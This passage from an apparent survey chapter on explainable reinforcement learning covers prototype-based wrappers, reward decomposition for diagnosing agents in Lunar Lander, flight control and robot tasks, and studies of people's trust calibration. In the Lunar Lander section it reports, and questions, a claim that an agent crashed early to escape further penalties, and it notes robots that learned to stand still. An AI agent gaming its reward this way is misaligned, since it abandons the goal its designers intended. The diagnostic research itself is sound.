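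The loss for this stage has five terms. The main one penalises wrong predictions of the agent's action. Two more come from ProtoPNet, one pulling each state towards a prototype for its own action and the other pushing it away from prototypes for other actions. The fourth keeps every prototype close to at least one recorded state, and the fifth is the isometry penalty.

A learned prototype is a vector that people cannot view directly, so every 25 passes through the training data, ProtoX replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest recorded state. The fourth term in the loss helps keep prototypes close to real states, so this replacement changes them little.

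Several prototypes often end up representing the same state. For the first Mario level, World 1-1, the researchers deliberately started with 350 prototypes, far more than they expected to need, and merged the duplicates after training, which left 17. The final models had 12 prototypes for the other Mario level, World 8-3, 33 for Pong and 42 for Seaquest. Merging does not have to change any prediction, because one prototype with a weight of 8 for jumping adds the same evidence as two identical prototypes with weights of 3 and 5. A person can look through 17 pictures in a few minutes, so the prototypes also serve as a rough global explanation of what the agent does.

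It is not always clear what such a picture represents, so Ragodos and colleagues overlaid the 60 states closest to a prototype and looked for what they had in common. One Seaquest prototype for firing showed an enemy entering from the right, and the overlaid states also had enemies on the right. A prototype for moving up showed a submarine with rescued divers and no enemies in front of it, which the researchers interpreted as a safe moment to go up for oxygen. In the overlay, though, the submarine was always in roughly the same place, while the oxygen level and the number of divers varied. The prototype may therefore represent the submarine's position on the screen rather than a need for oxygen.

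Some prototypes seemed to show the submarine shooting at nothing. The agent had learned to fire at enemies before they appeared on the screen, and an image of the current state can't show what the agent expects next. A list of expected rewards by time step, like the one Towers and colleagues use, might have made this behaviour clearer.

ProtoPNet shows which patch of a photograph matches which prototype, but ProtoX and PW-Net compare whole states. To find out which parts of a prototype matter, Ragodos and colleagues draw a saliency map of how much each part affects the similarity score. They used these maps to investigate, for example, a Mario agent that never jumps.

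### How closely ProtoX copies the agent

Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity on 10,000 new states for each game, and also at *flip points*, where the agent changes its action from one step to the next. The second test is important because agents often repeat the same action for many steps. If an agent changes its action once in 20 steps, a rule that always repeats the previous action has a fidelity of 95 per cent but is wrong at every change. People are also most likely to ask about these changes.

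The table compares ProtoX with three other ways of copying the agent. VIPER builds a decision tree, which people can read. GAIfO is a black-box method that learns by interacting with the game. ResNet-BC is an ordinary image network trained on the same recordings as ProtoX, so comparing the two shows how much the prototypes reduce fidelity. Each cell gives the percentage fidelity on all states, then at flip points.

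| Game | ProtoX | VIPER | GAIfO | ResNet-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95 / 84 | 45 / 44 | 19 / 22 | 95 / 80 |
| Seaquest | 96 / 87 | 31 / 24 | 11 / 6 | 98 / 99 |
| Mario 1-1 | 93 / 94 | not tested | 33 / 18 | 99 / 97 |
| Mario 8-3 | 95 / 89 | not tested | 25 / 16 | 99 / 99 |

Across all states, using prototypes reduced accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points compared with ResNet-BC. At flip points, the effect depended on the game. ProtoX did slightly better than ResNet-BC in Pong, but in Seaquest it was wrong at 13 per cent of flip points, compared with only 1 per cent for ResNet-BC. The recordings evidently contained enough information to predict the actions at those points, and ProtoX lost some of it.

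The large lead over VIPER is less informative. A decision tree cannot work directly with images, so the researchers gave it features such as the ball's coordinates, and its result depends on their quality. They limited the tree to ten levels, which already produced thousands of nodes, and more levels raised its fidelity by less than 3 points. It is fair to conclude that this tree was both harder to read and less accurate. The researchers also ran every experiment with a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

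At one flip point in the first Mario level, the agent switched from running to jumping over a pipe. The two frames look almost the same, but ProtoX matched the first to a prototype of Mario running with nothing in the way and the second to a prototype of him jumping over a green pipe. The method is meant to explain actions by identifying such changes in the agent's situation, even when the screen looks nearly the same.

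### Which network acts

After training, PW-Net becomes the acting policy. The wrapper's sum determines the pedal command, and the agent's original last layer no longer has any effect. With ProtoX, the original agent still chooses every action, and ProtoX receives the same states and predicts the agent's actions.

| | PW-Net | ProtoX |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The agent's own, frozen | A new one, trained on recordings |
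| Prototypes | A person chooses them | Learned, then moved onto recorded states |
| Weights | A person sets them | Learned |
| Access needed | The agent's network and a record of its actions | A record of states and actions |
| After training | Replaces the agent's last layer | Runs beside the agent |

This matters when the explained model and the original agent choose different actions. If PW-Net brakes where the original agent would have held its speed, the comparisons still explain what the car did, because they produced the braking. If ProtoX predicts a jump and the agent keeps running, ProtoX explains a jump that did not happen. An observer can see what the agent did and discard the explanation for that step. The problem is harder to notice when ProtoX predicts the right action for the wrong reason, like the copy of the small car that brakes for white stripes instead of pedestrians.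 ProtoX has its own encoder, so it may rely on parts of the image that the agent ignores.

Despite its advantage, PW-Net changes the car's driving policy by replacing its last layer, so tests of the original policy no longer fully apply. A company that has spent a year testing a policy may not want to change it to make it explainable. ProtoX leaves the tested policy unchanged.

The two methods also require different levels of access to the agent. To build a PW-Net, someone needs the agent's weights and must be able to separate its encoder from its last layer. An outside investigator could train ProtoX from only a log of what a car saw and did, without a simulator or the manufacturer's cooperation. But ProtoX can only learn prototypes from situations in the log. If the log contains no pedestrians, ProtoX will have to explain the car's first encounter with one by its resemblance to something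 else.

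## Who or what should choose the prototypes?

An engineer who builds a PW-Net for the small car can look through recorded scenes and pick one that shows a pedestrian about to cross. This is slow, and another engineer might pick a different scene. It is hardly possible for some agents, such as the simulated body in HumanoidStandup, which learns to get up from the ground using 17 joint controls. Its state is a long list of numbers, and few people could tell from such a list which state best represents turning the left hip.

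An algorithm can choose the prototypes instead of a person, as ProtoX does. This saves labour, but the agent may perform worse, or the prototypes may mean nothing to the people who look at them.

### A common pool of learned prototypes

Borzillo and colleagues developed Shared-PW-Net, a version of PW-Net that learns its prototypes. All actions share one pool of prototypes, and every comparison uses the same projection instead of a separate one for each prototype. Each action has two or three slots, and training assigns one prototype to each slot.

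The idea comes from ProtoPool, an image classifier introduced in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021). Different bird species can have the same kind of wing, so they can share a prototype for it. On average, 2.73 classes shared each prototype.

A slot either holds a prototype or does not, but a network learns by small adjustments. Each slot therefore starts with a mixture of prototypes, which gradually narrows to one:

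share of prototype i = exp((q_i + η_i) / τ) / Σ_m exp((q_m + η_m) / τ)

Here q_i is a learned score for prototype i, η_i is random noise that makes training try different prototypes, and τ is the temperature. Without noise, two prototypes with scores of 2 and 1 have shares of 73 and 27 per cent at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first has more than 99.99 per cent. Borzillo and colleagues lower τ from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the data. They also add a penalty that discourages an action's slots from choosing the same prototype.

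The prototypes start from typical states. For each action in Car Racing, the program collects the states in which the agent used that action more strongly than average. It then uses k-means to divide these states into a set number of clusters, and takes the centre of each cluster as an initial prototype. After ten passes, it replaces each prototype with the nearest recorded state, and repeats this every second pass.

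The clustering helped most when there were few prototypes. With four, it raised the average Car Racing reward from 211 to 219, but with six, a random start already reached 219. The clustering made no consistent difference in Pong.

In one trained network, a prototype of a left-hand bend was used for both steering and acceleration, and two prototypes of right-hand bends were used for both steering and braking. A close match with a right-hand bend therefore doesn't indicate a single action. Xiong and colleagues fixed the weights in their energy controller to avoid this kind of overlap.

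Sharing prototypes can make a model much harder to follow. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) showed people the ten prototypes that best matched a photograph, with their scores and classes, and asked them to guess the classifier's answer. People guessed correctly 96 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet but only 49 per cent for ProtoPool. The problem is probably smaller for Shared-PW-Net, because the racing agent has only six prototypes and three controls, while ProtoPool used 202 prototypes for 200 bird species. A person can quickly read the racing agent's whole assignment of prototypes to controls.

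### Choosing the examples before training the wrapper

In March 2026, Vamshi and Yang proposed principal prototype analysis, which first chooses the prototypes and then trains an ordinary PW-Net around them. They separated the two stages because an earlier attempt to learn the prototypes and the actions together had performed badly.

The first stage uses a recording of the agent's encoded states, sorted into classes by action. A small network turns each encoded state into 50 numbers. Each class has a *proxy*, a learned vector that represents it. Training combines two losses.

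The proxy-anchor loss pulls states towards the proxy of their own class and pushes them away from the others. If d is the distance between a state's vector and a proxy, the loss is:

proxy loss = average over proxies of log(1 + Σ exp(α(d − ε))), summed over states in the proxy's class

+ average over proxies of log(1 + Σ exp(−α(d − ε))), summed over all other states

The first average covers only the classes present in the current batch. ε is a margin, and a larger α concentrates training on the worst-placed states. The published formula reverses the two signs before α. That would push states away from their own proxy, which contradicts the paper's description. The reversal is probably a mistake, since the loss originally used similarity, which rises as distance falls.

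The manifold loss preserves the shape of the data. It closely follows *Piecewise-Linear Manifolds for Deep Metric Learning* (Bhatnagar and Ahuja, 2024), which presents a method for grouping similar images without labels. The loss assumes that the encoded states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, whose small regions are almost flat. The program fits a flat, three-dimensional patch around a state by adding neighbouring states one at a time and leaving out those that do not fit.

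To compare two states, the program measures how far one lies off the other's patch (o) and how far away it is along the patch (p):

similarity = 1 / (1 + o²)^A × 1 / (1 + p)^B

It calculates this in both directions and takes the average, s. The loss compares the result with the distance between the two states' vectors:

manifold loss = Σ (δ(1 − s) − distance)², summed over pairs of states

Vamshi and Yang set δ to 2 and, in some tests, A to 4 and B to 0.5. At those settings, a state 1 unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, so training moves the two vectors towards a distance of 0.59. A state 1 unit off the patch has a similarity of 0.06 and a target distance of 1.88. These target distances hold if the similarity is the same in each direction. For the small car, moving along a patch might mean taking the same bend slightly faster, while moving off it might mean that a pedestrian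 has appeared.

After training, the program selects the recorded state nearest to each class's proxy as the prototype for that class. It uses a slowly updated copy of the proxy because the copy is more stable. The first stage takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two if the similarity calculations run in parallel.

With only one prototype per class, the small car's engineer would see a single example of braking, even though the car brakes for several different reasons. When Vamshi and Yang used more prototypes, the reward in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, rose and then levelled off, but in Pong it rose and then fell.

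### Turning continuous actions into classes

The first stage needs one action class for each state, but a racing car can steer and brake at the same time, each by any amount. Vamshi and Yang write each Car Racing action as four numbers, for accelerating, braking, steering left and steering right, and label the state with the action that has the largest number. For other agents, they use the control with the largest absolute value. They also pass the numbers through a sigmoid, which does not change which one is largest.

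If the car brakes at 0.3 and steers left at 0.5, the label is "left". The label leaves out the braking, and it would be the same if the car steered left at 0.9. For a robot's joints, the label also leaves out the direction, so bending a knee hard and straightening it hard belong to the same class, and the class's single prototype can show only one of these movements.

In the second stage, the wrapper still learns to reproduce the full continuous action, so the robot can bend and straighten its knee normally. The labels only affect which examples the program chooses, but those examples are the explanation people see.

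### How well the wrapped agents perform

The table shows the average rewards that Vamshi and Yang report. In the last row, the wrapper learns its prototypes and its actions together.

| Prototypes | Car Racing | Pong | BipedalWalker | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 219.56 | 12.07 | 312.32 | 214.75 |
| Human-chosen (PW-Net) | 220.72 | 10.72 | 308.27 | 216.38 |
| Automatic (principal prototype analysis) | 220.91 | 14.96 | 312.10 | 218.01 |
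| k-means centres | −1.56 | −19.47 | −105.68 | −423.41 |
| Jointly learned (PW-Net*) | −10.23 | 8.64 | 197.85 | 131.01 |

The label "human-chosen" is accurate only for Car Racing and Pong. In the other two tasks, the states are lists of numbers, and a program chose the examples by a simple rule. One passage of the paper describes the rule as finding the recorded example closest to a pure action, with one control fully on and the rest off, while another describes it as averaging the states in each class.

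The automatic prototypes did about as well as the original agent or better in all four tasks. Their lead over the human-chosen prototypes in Pong is less certain than it looks, because Vamshi and Yang could not repeat the human selection. They instead copied the PW-Net figures for Car Racing and Pong from Kenny and colleagues without running those tests again.

Borzillo and colleagues use the name PW-Net* for a different network from the one in the table's last row. Theirs has a single projection, learns its final weights and moves its prototypes onto real states only once, at the end. It scored 112 in Car Racing, compared with −10 for the network in the table.

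Neither result proves that joint learning must fail. Shared-PW-Net also learns its prototypes and actions together, and it scored slightly higher than the original agent in the same tests of Car Racing (219) and Pong (13). Vamshi and Yang did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear whether a separate first stage is any better than a well-designed joint method.

### Building the policy from examples at the start

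All these wrappers need an already trained agent. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) instead trained a policy made of prototypes from scratch. They argue that a simple policy may need a different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running, and that it would not find this strategy by imitating the complex policy.

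Each prototype is a state with an action attached, and the agent's average action is a weighted mixture:

action = Σ w_i a_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

w_i = c_i × exp(−τ × squared distance to prototype i)

Here a_i is the prototype's action, c_i is a learned weight, and τ is a fixed number that controls how quickly a prototype's influence fades with distance. The extra 1 represents a default action of doing nothing. If a braking prototype (action −1) has a w of 3 and an accelerating prototype (action +1) has a w of 1, the command is (−3 + 1) / (1 + 4) = −0.4. In an unfamiliar state, both values of w are close to zero, so the default action dominates. An engineer can recognise this from the prototypes' low combined share of the total weight.

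The algorithm adjusts the actions and weights in small steps, but it picks prototypes only from states the agent has visited. The selection favors sets in which each visited state is close to one prototype and far from the others. A separate neural network still estimates values during training.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on seven control tasks against PPO and TRPO, two standard methods with neural-network policies. With the largest number of prototypes, 20 or 40 depending on the task, it beat PPO on five tasks and TRPO on two. With the smallest number, which made the policy much easier to inspect, it lost to both on every task. Ten prototypes were enough for a four-legged robot to walk. A one-legged robot relied on only three of its ten prototypes, which showed it pushing off, turning its ankle and landing. A two-legged robot never learned to walk, even with 40.

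The researchers also let ordinary training adjust the prototypes freely. In every walking task, at least one of these versions earned more reward, but some prototypes showed impossible poses, with parts of the robot's body colliding. Videos of the prototypes no longer helped to explain how the robot moved. Real states are easier to understand, but restricting prototypes to them can reduce the reward somewhat.

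This method measures distance directly between states. That works for joint angles but poorly for camera images, because two pictures of the same street can differ in almost every pixel.

### Using past cases instead of a fixed list

*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that learns from a log of past decisions. For every decision, it selects new examples from the log instead of using a fixed set of prototypes.

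1. A network turns the current situation and a possible action into a vector, from which a linear formula predicts the outcome.
2. The program finds a small set of logged cases whose weighted average comes as close as possible to that vector.
3. It applies the same weights to the outcomes of those cases to estimate the action's value.
4. It repeats this for many possible actions and picks the one with the highest estimate.

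If braking now is represented as a mix of two cases, weighted 60 per cent to one with a return of 50 and 40 per cent to one with a return of 40, its estimated value is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46. The explanation consists of those two cases and their outcomes.

Some actions are not close to any average of past cases in the log, so the program rejects the worst-matching actions before choosing. In a task where the agent balanced pendulums with varying dynamics, the score was −1.25 when the program rejected half the actions and −853 when it rejected none (higher is better). A controller that used only the single nearest case scored −690.

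Sun and colleagues also used records from more than 6,000 hospital patients to imitate doctors' decisions about oxygen therapy. Their method was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network.

Nobody has to choose prototypes in advance, but no short list of them describes the whole policy. The network determines which cases count as similar, so a doctor may not see why it has matched two patients. The recordings in the log also influence the agent's decisions. In a maze with two good routes, removing some recordings of one route made the agent take the other more often.

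### What a matching reward can show

If a wrapped agent gets as much reward as the original, it can still do the task. This is a minimum requirement, because if the wrapped agent cannot keep the car on the track, its examples are a poor guide to how the original agent drives.

Two agents can earn the same reward while acting differently. In Car Racing, Shared-PW-Net had a mean squared error of 0.44 in copying the agent's actions, compared with 0.06 for PW-Net, but both scored about 219. In Pong, Shared-PW-Net chose the agent's action only 88 per cent of the time and scored slightly more than the agent. This is good for someone who wants a better player, but not for someone who wants to explain the original agent. Ragodos and colleagues designed ProtoX to explain the original agent, so they aimed for high fidelity rather than a high score.

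Matching the original agent's reward does not show that the prototypes are well chosen. In HumanoidStandup, the reward was 75,113 with automatic prototypes, 74,980 with prototypes chosen by a simple rule, and 74,931 for the original agent, each with an uncertainty of about 800. The results may be similar because training can adjust PW-Net's projections to produce the right actions from quite different prototypes. The k-means results suggest that this flexibility has limits. Training the same wrapper around randomly chosen states would be a useful test. If the reward hardly fell, reward would not be evidence for any particular choice of prototypes.

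People also have to recognise the resemblance. All but one of Davoodi and colleagues' image classifiers reached the required 70 per cent accuracy on every set of images, but people judged the matched part of a photograph to be conceptually similar to its prototype in at most 43 per cent of cases. When Vamshi and Yang asked people to rate the Car Racing prototypes, the human-chosen ones scored slightly higher for every action except acceleration, although the two sets had earned almost the same reward.

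## What have these explanations revealed about trained agents?

Agents with the same score can choose their actions for different reasons, some of them faulty. Developers have used component values and prototypes to look for faults that the score doesn't show. A fault identified this way is only a hypothesis until it is tested, as are claims based on saliency maps. The best test is to change the suspected cause and check whether the agent's behavior changes as expected, but few published cases include such a test.

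### Shaping rewards and crashes in Lunar Lander

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues split the reward of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, into eight components. The agent gains 100 points for landing safely, loses 100 for crashing, and loses points separately for fuel used by the main engine and by the side engines. The other four are *shaping rewards*, which a designer adds to guide learning although they are not part of the real goal. They depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

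An agent trained with drDQN learned to land safely. In one state near the pad, it fired the main engine instead of doing nothing. The researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most there, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the MSX. Most of the agent's other decisions followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that the shaping rewards governed the policy almost entirely, which matters because the designer's actual goal is safe landings.

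They did not test this by training an agent with weaker shaping rewards, and there is a more harmless explanation. An RDX changes only one action, so a good lander may be able to make up for a missed burn a moment later, leaving the two crash values almost equal. The crash penalty could still have taught the agent to land carefully. Training an agent without that penalty would help settle the question.

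A second agent, trained with HRA, never learned to land. It either flew out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. Before one crash, the RDX showed that the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent crashed early to escape further penalties, and attributed this to HRA maximising each component independently.

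Agents trained on the same rewards with drDQN and decomposed SARSA did learn to land, which is good evidence against HRA. The idea that the agent crashes to escape future penalties is less convincing, at least for fuel. HRA calculates the fuel value as if the agent will save fuel from the next step on, so it predicts no later fuel penalties that a crash could prevent. A simpler explanation is that firing the engine brings an immediate penalty, while the landing value is calculated as if the agent can always start landing later.

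The HRA agent also predicted large positive values for some penalties, including the one for speed, although the value of a pure penalty can never be above zero. The researchers attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. Its changing step sizes can produce small positive values early in training, which then enter the training targets and grow. They do not report testing this explanation with a different optimiser. The total Q-value would probably not have revealed the error, because a total that includes a landing bonus can correctly be positive.

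### Repairing agents with component values

MacGlashan and colleagues tested more of their diagnoses. They worked with SAC-D, their version of soft actor-critic with a split critic, and first needed a way to tell which components affect a continuous action. A component can have a large value without affecting the action. If the small car will earn 60 points of progress however hard it presses the pedal, the progress component doesn't affect how hard it should press.

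Their measure, *influence*, removes one component and calculates how much this changes the direction in which the agent would adjust its action:

influence of c = λ · ‖∇Q − ∇(Q − Q_c)‖ = λ · ‖∇Q_c‖

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is a fixed step size. The second form follows if each component has a weight of 1, because the component values then sum to the total value. Suppose pressing the pedal slightly harder raises the progress value at a rate of 4, lowers the collision value at a rate of 1, and leaves the fuel value unchanged. Progress then has 80 per cent of the influence, collisions have 20 per cent, and fuel has none.

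In ten Lunar Lander runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept, on average, a large share of the influence throughout training. The crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and then less. This agrees with the 2019 finding, although the algorithm and measure were different. But influence also concerns a small change to one action, so the harmless explanation remains possible.

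The researchers then used component values to find and treat three problems.

A trained lander's predictions mostly matched the rewards it later received, except that its landing value stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waits many steps before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's input doesn't change during the wait, so the agent cannot tell whether the reward is one step away or thirty. The researchers added an input that counts the time since the craft stopped moving. They trained two new value networks on the same 2,000 recorded flights, one with this input and one without, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the input, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation with the actual returns rose from 0.521 to 0.996. This confirms that the missing input explains the flat value estimate, but it does not show that adding the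 input improves landing, since both networks predicted the results of the old policy.

**Impossible values.** The crash value tended to drift above zero once the agent had learned to land, a milder form of the error from 2019. The researchers capped the training target at zero and added a penalty for positive predictions:

target for crash = min(0, r_crash + γ · Q_crash(s′, a′))

The predictions then stayed negative, but the agent learned no better than before. The error was also most obvious when the store of past experience held only 20,000 steps instead of the usual million, and the demonstration used this smaller store.

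In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, a two-legged robot has to cross pits and other obstacles. An untrained robot is far more likely to fall than to walk, and some robots learned to stand still. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted forward reward was close to zero. The researchers inferred that the penalty was stopping the robot from trying to walk, so they cut the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to 1. Over the first 200,000 training updates, robots trained this way moved forward significantly more than robots with a constant penalty.

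The third case is the best example of a tested explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause, trained new agents and got the result they had predicted. The change made learning faster, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that SAC-D eventually learns good policies in both games without any of these changes.

They also tested whether training in Ant was unstable because falls were rare. In a version where episodes never ended early, the large errors mostly disappeared, and SAC-D performed much closer to ordinary SAC.

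### An aircraft that drifts off its reference

Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applied drDQN to a simulated Cessna Citation 500, a small business jet. Twenty times a second, the agent could move the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, by 0.1 degrees in either direction or leave it alone. It had to follow a changing target for the pitch angle. The reward had three components, all penalties:

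- up to 1 point for missing the target angle, in proportion to the error
- 0.3 points when the load factor, the g-force passengers feel, was outside 0.7 to 1.3
- 0.6 points when the aircraft was below 1,900 metres

Some explanations showed sensible trade-offs. In one test, following the target would have taken the aircraft below 1,900 metres. The tracking component still determined the action at 18.6 seconds, but at 20.6 seconds the altitude component outweighed it and the aircraft began to pull up.

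The aircraft also drifted briefly from its target needlessly. Twelve seconds into another test, the load factor was about 1, far from either limit, but the RDX showed that the comfort component had determined the action. Lemos inferred that the agent was misjudging the comfort penalty. An ordinary DQN agent drifted in a similar way, but its single Q-value did not show why.

Lemos suggested a more gradual comfort penalty and a stronger learning algorithm, but tried neither. A simpler check would have been to run the simulation forward from 12 seconds with each action. Because the simulation had no wind or turbulence, this would have shown how much comfort penalty actually followed.

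Lemos introduced the *dominant reward explanation* (DRX), which counts how often each component appears in MSX⁺ over a stretch of flight. A two-second stretch contains 40 decisions, each with two rejected actions, so the count covers 80 comparisons. After the aircraft pulled up, the comfort component still appeared often, even though the load factor was back well within its limits. Lemos took this as a sign that the agent had not fully learned the best policy for that part of the flight.

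The penalties also depend on height, which makes the bars harder to read. Early agents trained unstably, so Lemos multiplied all three penalties by ten above 1,915 metres. A 3-degree error therefore incurs a penalty of 1 point per step above that height and 0.1 below it. The agent can improve its tracking value by descending as well as by tracking more accurately. An engineer who read the tracking bar as a measure of accuracy alone would miss this incentive.

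Across 25 training runs of each method, drDQN ended with about the same reward as DQN but took almost three times as long to train, because it had a separate network for each reward component.

### A robot arm that picks cubes

Lu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with a suction cup to pick up coloured cubes and leave bowls alone. The shape component of the reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. The colour component runs from 0 for red to 1 for purple, in rainbow order. A separate network for each component takes an image of the table and outputs a value for grasping at each pixel.

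The arm chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. In the flying robot's landing task, both methods reached 90 per cent. The separate components did not make performance worse, but the paper doesn't report any faults that they helped find.

One of its own examples might contain a fault. The arm preferred a blue cube to a red one:

| Component | Blue cube | Red cube | Difference |
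|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.557 | 0.017 | +0.540 |
| Shape | 0.516 | 0.745 | −0.229 |
| Total | 1.073 | 0.762 | +0.311 |

The researchers gave these numbers to ChatGPT, and its explanation matched the table: the blue cube's better colour outweighed its lower shape value. But both objects are cubes, so a successful grasp of either earns the same shape reward. Grasping the blue cube should earn 1.8 points immediately, 1 for shape and 0.8 for colour, well above the estimated total of 1.073. Unless the researchers rescaled the numbers, the network's estimate either allowed for many failed grasps or was too low. The fluent explanation made these discrepancies easy to overlook.

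### Aviation and telecommunications since 2024

Reward decomposition has spread to other kinds of control. Saulières lists its use in close air combat. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies it to cooperating agents that adjust the compression of virtual-reality video. The survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) calls it a promising way to understand agents in wireless networks.

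Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a DQN agent to steer one aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They list reward decomposition among their evaluation methods but elsewhere describe it as a planned addition, and the results they discuss come from a flight path and saliency maps.

In the maps, the zone's coordinates had the most weight while the aircraft was passing the zone, which the researchers interpreted as attention to safety. But the zone was in the same place in every training flight, so the agent never had to learn what happens when those coordinates change. High sensitivity to them is therefore weak evidence that the agent represents where the zone is. Moving the zone would be an easy way to test this.

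*Strategy Masking* (2025) describes a method that could help developers test what they infer from component values by adjusting the weight of each one. A component with a weight of 0 no longer affects the agent's choice. The method is meant to steer agents away from unwanted behaviour, but a developer could also use it to switch off a lander's shaping rewards and see whether it still lands. In an already trained agent, this is only a quick check, because the remaining component values still estimate returns under the old policy. Applying the weights during training, which the method also allows, would give a stronger test.

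### The Mario agent that never jumps

Ragodos and colleagues tried to use prototypes to diagnose a fault in an agent. They deliberately trained a Super Mario agent that never jumps, so it always runs into the first Goomba, a small walking enemy, and dies. They then trained ProtoX on recordings of this agent and used it to explain a state in which Mario was running into the Goomba.

The closest prototype came from the start of the level, where Mario can run without obstacles. The researchers covered patches of the prototype to see which ones affected its similarity to the current state, and patches of sky mattered most. They concluded that the agent fails because it looks only at the blue sky.

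For comparison, they gave the same state to a ProtoX trained on a good agent. It chose a prototype in which Mario jumps and hits a brick to kill a Goomba, and the important patches were around Mario.

The sky map describes ProtoX, not the agent. ProtoX has its own encoder, so the agent may not use the sky at all.

This agent is also an especially poor one to learn from because it never jumps, so ProtoX can predict its behaviour near a Goomba without detecting the Goomba. Training on the recordings therefore does little to make ProtoX focus on the enemy rather than the sky. The agent's own network might still detect the Goomba well but never have learned that jumping helps.

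The researchers had trained the agent themselves, so they could have tested their conclusion directly by covering the sky in the agent's input, then the Goomba, and measuring how its action probabilities changed. They report no such test. The fault was also no surprise, since they had created it and anyone watching the game could see it.

The matched prototype supports a more modest conclusion, that the agent responds to a Goomba as it does to open ground. That could help an investigator who has only recordings of an unfamiliar agent. The same kind of map from PW-Net would be better evidence, because PW-Net's similarity scores determine the action and come from the agent's own encoder.

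### Wrong priorities, wrong estimates and wrong groupings

Reward decomposition and prototypes are suited to finding different faults. Suppose the small car fails to brake for a pedestrian at night. There are at least three possible causes:

- **Wrong priorities.** The car expects a collision penalty, but the reward for progress outweighs it. An RDX would show this directly, and the designer could raise the penalty and retrain.
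- **A wrong value estimate.** The car's features distinguish the pedestrian from an empty road, but the critic predicts almost no collision penalty. The engineer could find this error by comparing the prediction with what happens in repeated simulations, as MacGlashan and colleagues did for the landing reward.
- **A wrong grouping.** The encoder gives the pedestrian nearly the same features as a lamp post, and the closest prototype is "clear road ahead". Raising the collision penalty might only make the car brake for lamp posts too. The engineer would need to add night scenes to the training data or improve the encoder.

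Component values alone may not distinguish the last two causes, because the predicted collision penalty is close to zero in both. Comparing the state with prototypes using the car's own encoder could help. If the state matches "pedestrian about to cross" and the collision value is still near zero, the error is more likely to be in the value estimate. If it matches "clear road ahead", the engineer should check the features first.

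## Do people predict an agent better when they see these explanations?

Developers have used component values and prototypes to find faults in agents, but they know how the explanations work. A passenger, a safety driver or a new engineer might learn nothing from the same bars and pictures, or form a false idea of the agent. To test this, researchers show people an agent and its explanations, then ask questions with right answers, such as what the agent will do next, which reward it prioritizes, or whether it is about to fail.

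### Trust and calibrated trust

Many studies ask people how much they trust an agent, but more trust is not always better. If the small car is about to hit someone at a crossing, its passenger should distrust it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) define calibration as aligning people's trust with what the model can do, so that trust is high where the agent does well and low where it does badly. They point out that researchers often measure calibration with overall trust ratings unconnected to the model's performance.

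Suppose two passengers rate the small car's safety from 1 to 5 in 20 scenes, and the car fails in 10 of them. One passenger rates every scene 3, while the other rates the safe scenes 5 and the failures 1. Both average 3, but only the second can tell when to brake. An explanation that raised the first passenger's ratings to 4 in every scene would increase trust without improving calibration.

Researchers can also measure calibration by what people do. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), people supervised an agent playing Pong and chose when to take over from it. A takeover counted as correct if the choice of action mattered at that moment and the agent either did not treat that choice as important or was going to pick the wrong action. Participants also rated their trust on a five-point scale.

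Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field relies too much on people's opinions of explanations. Ratings of confidence or understanding don't show whether an explanation helps people find a bug or work with the agent. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings as a complement to tests of what people can do.

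### Predicting the next attack

In 2019, Anderson and colleagues tested component bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 78 per cent had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Each person attended a two-hour lab session.

The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage. One group of participants saw only the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw component bars, and a fourth saw both.

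At each of 14 decisions, people predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, each worth 25 per cent.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of variation |
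|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The share of variation, calculated from F and the number of participants, is the fraction of the spread in scores associated with the explanation. It was at most about one eighth. The positive result for bars also includes the group that saw both explanations. Neither bars alone nor maps alone improved scores significantly over no explanation.

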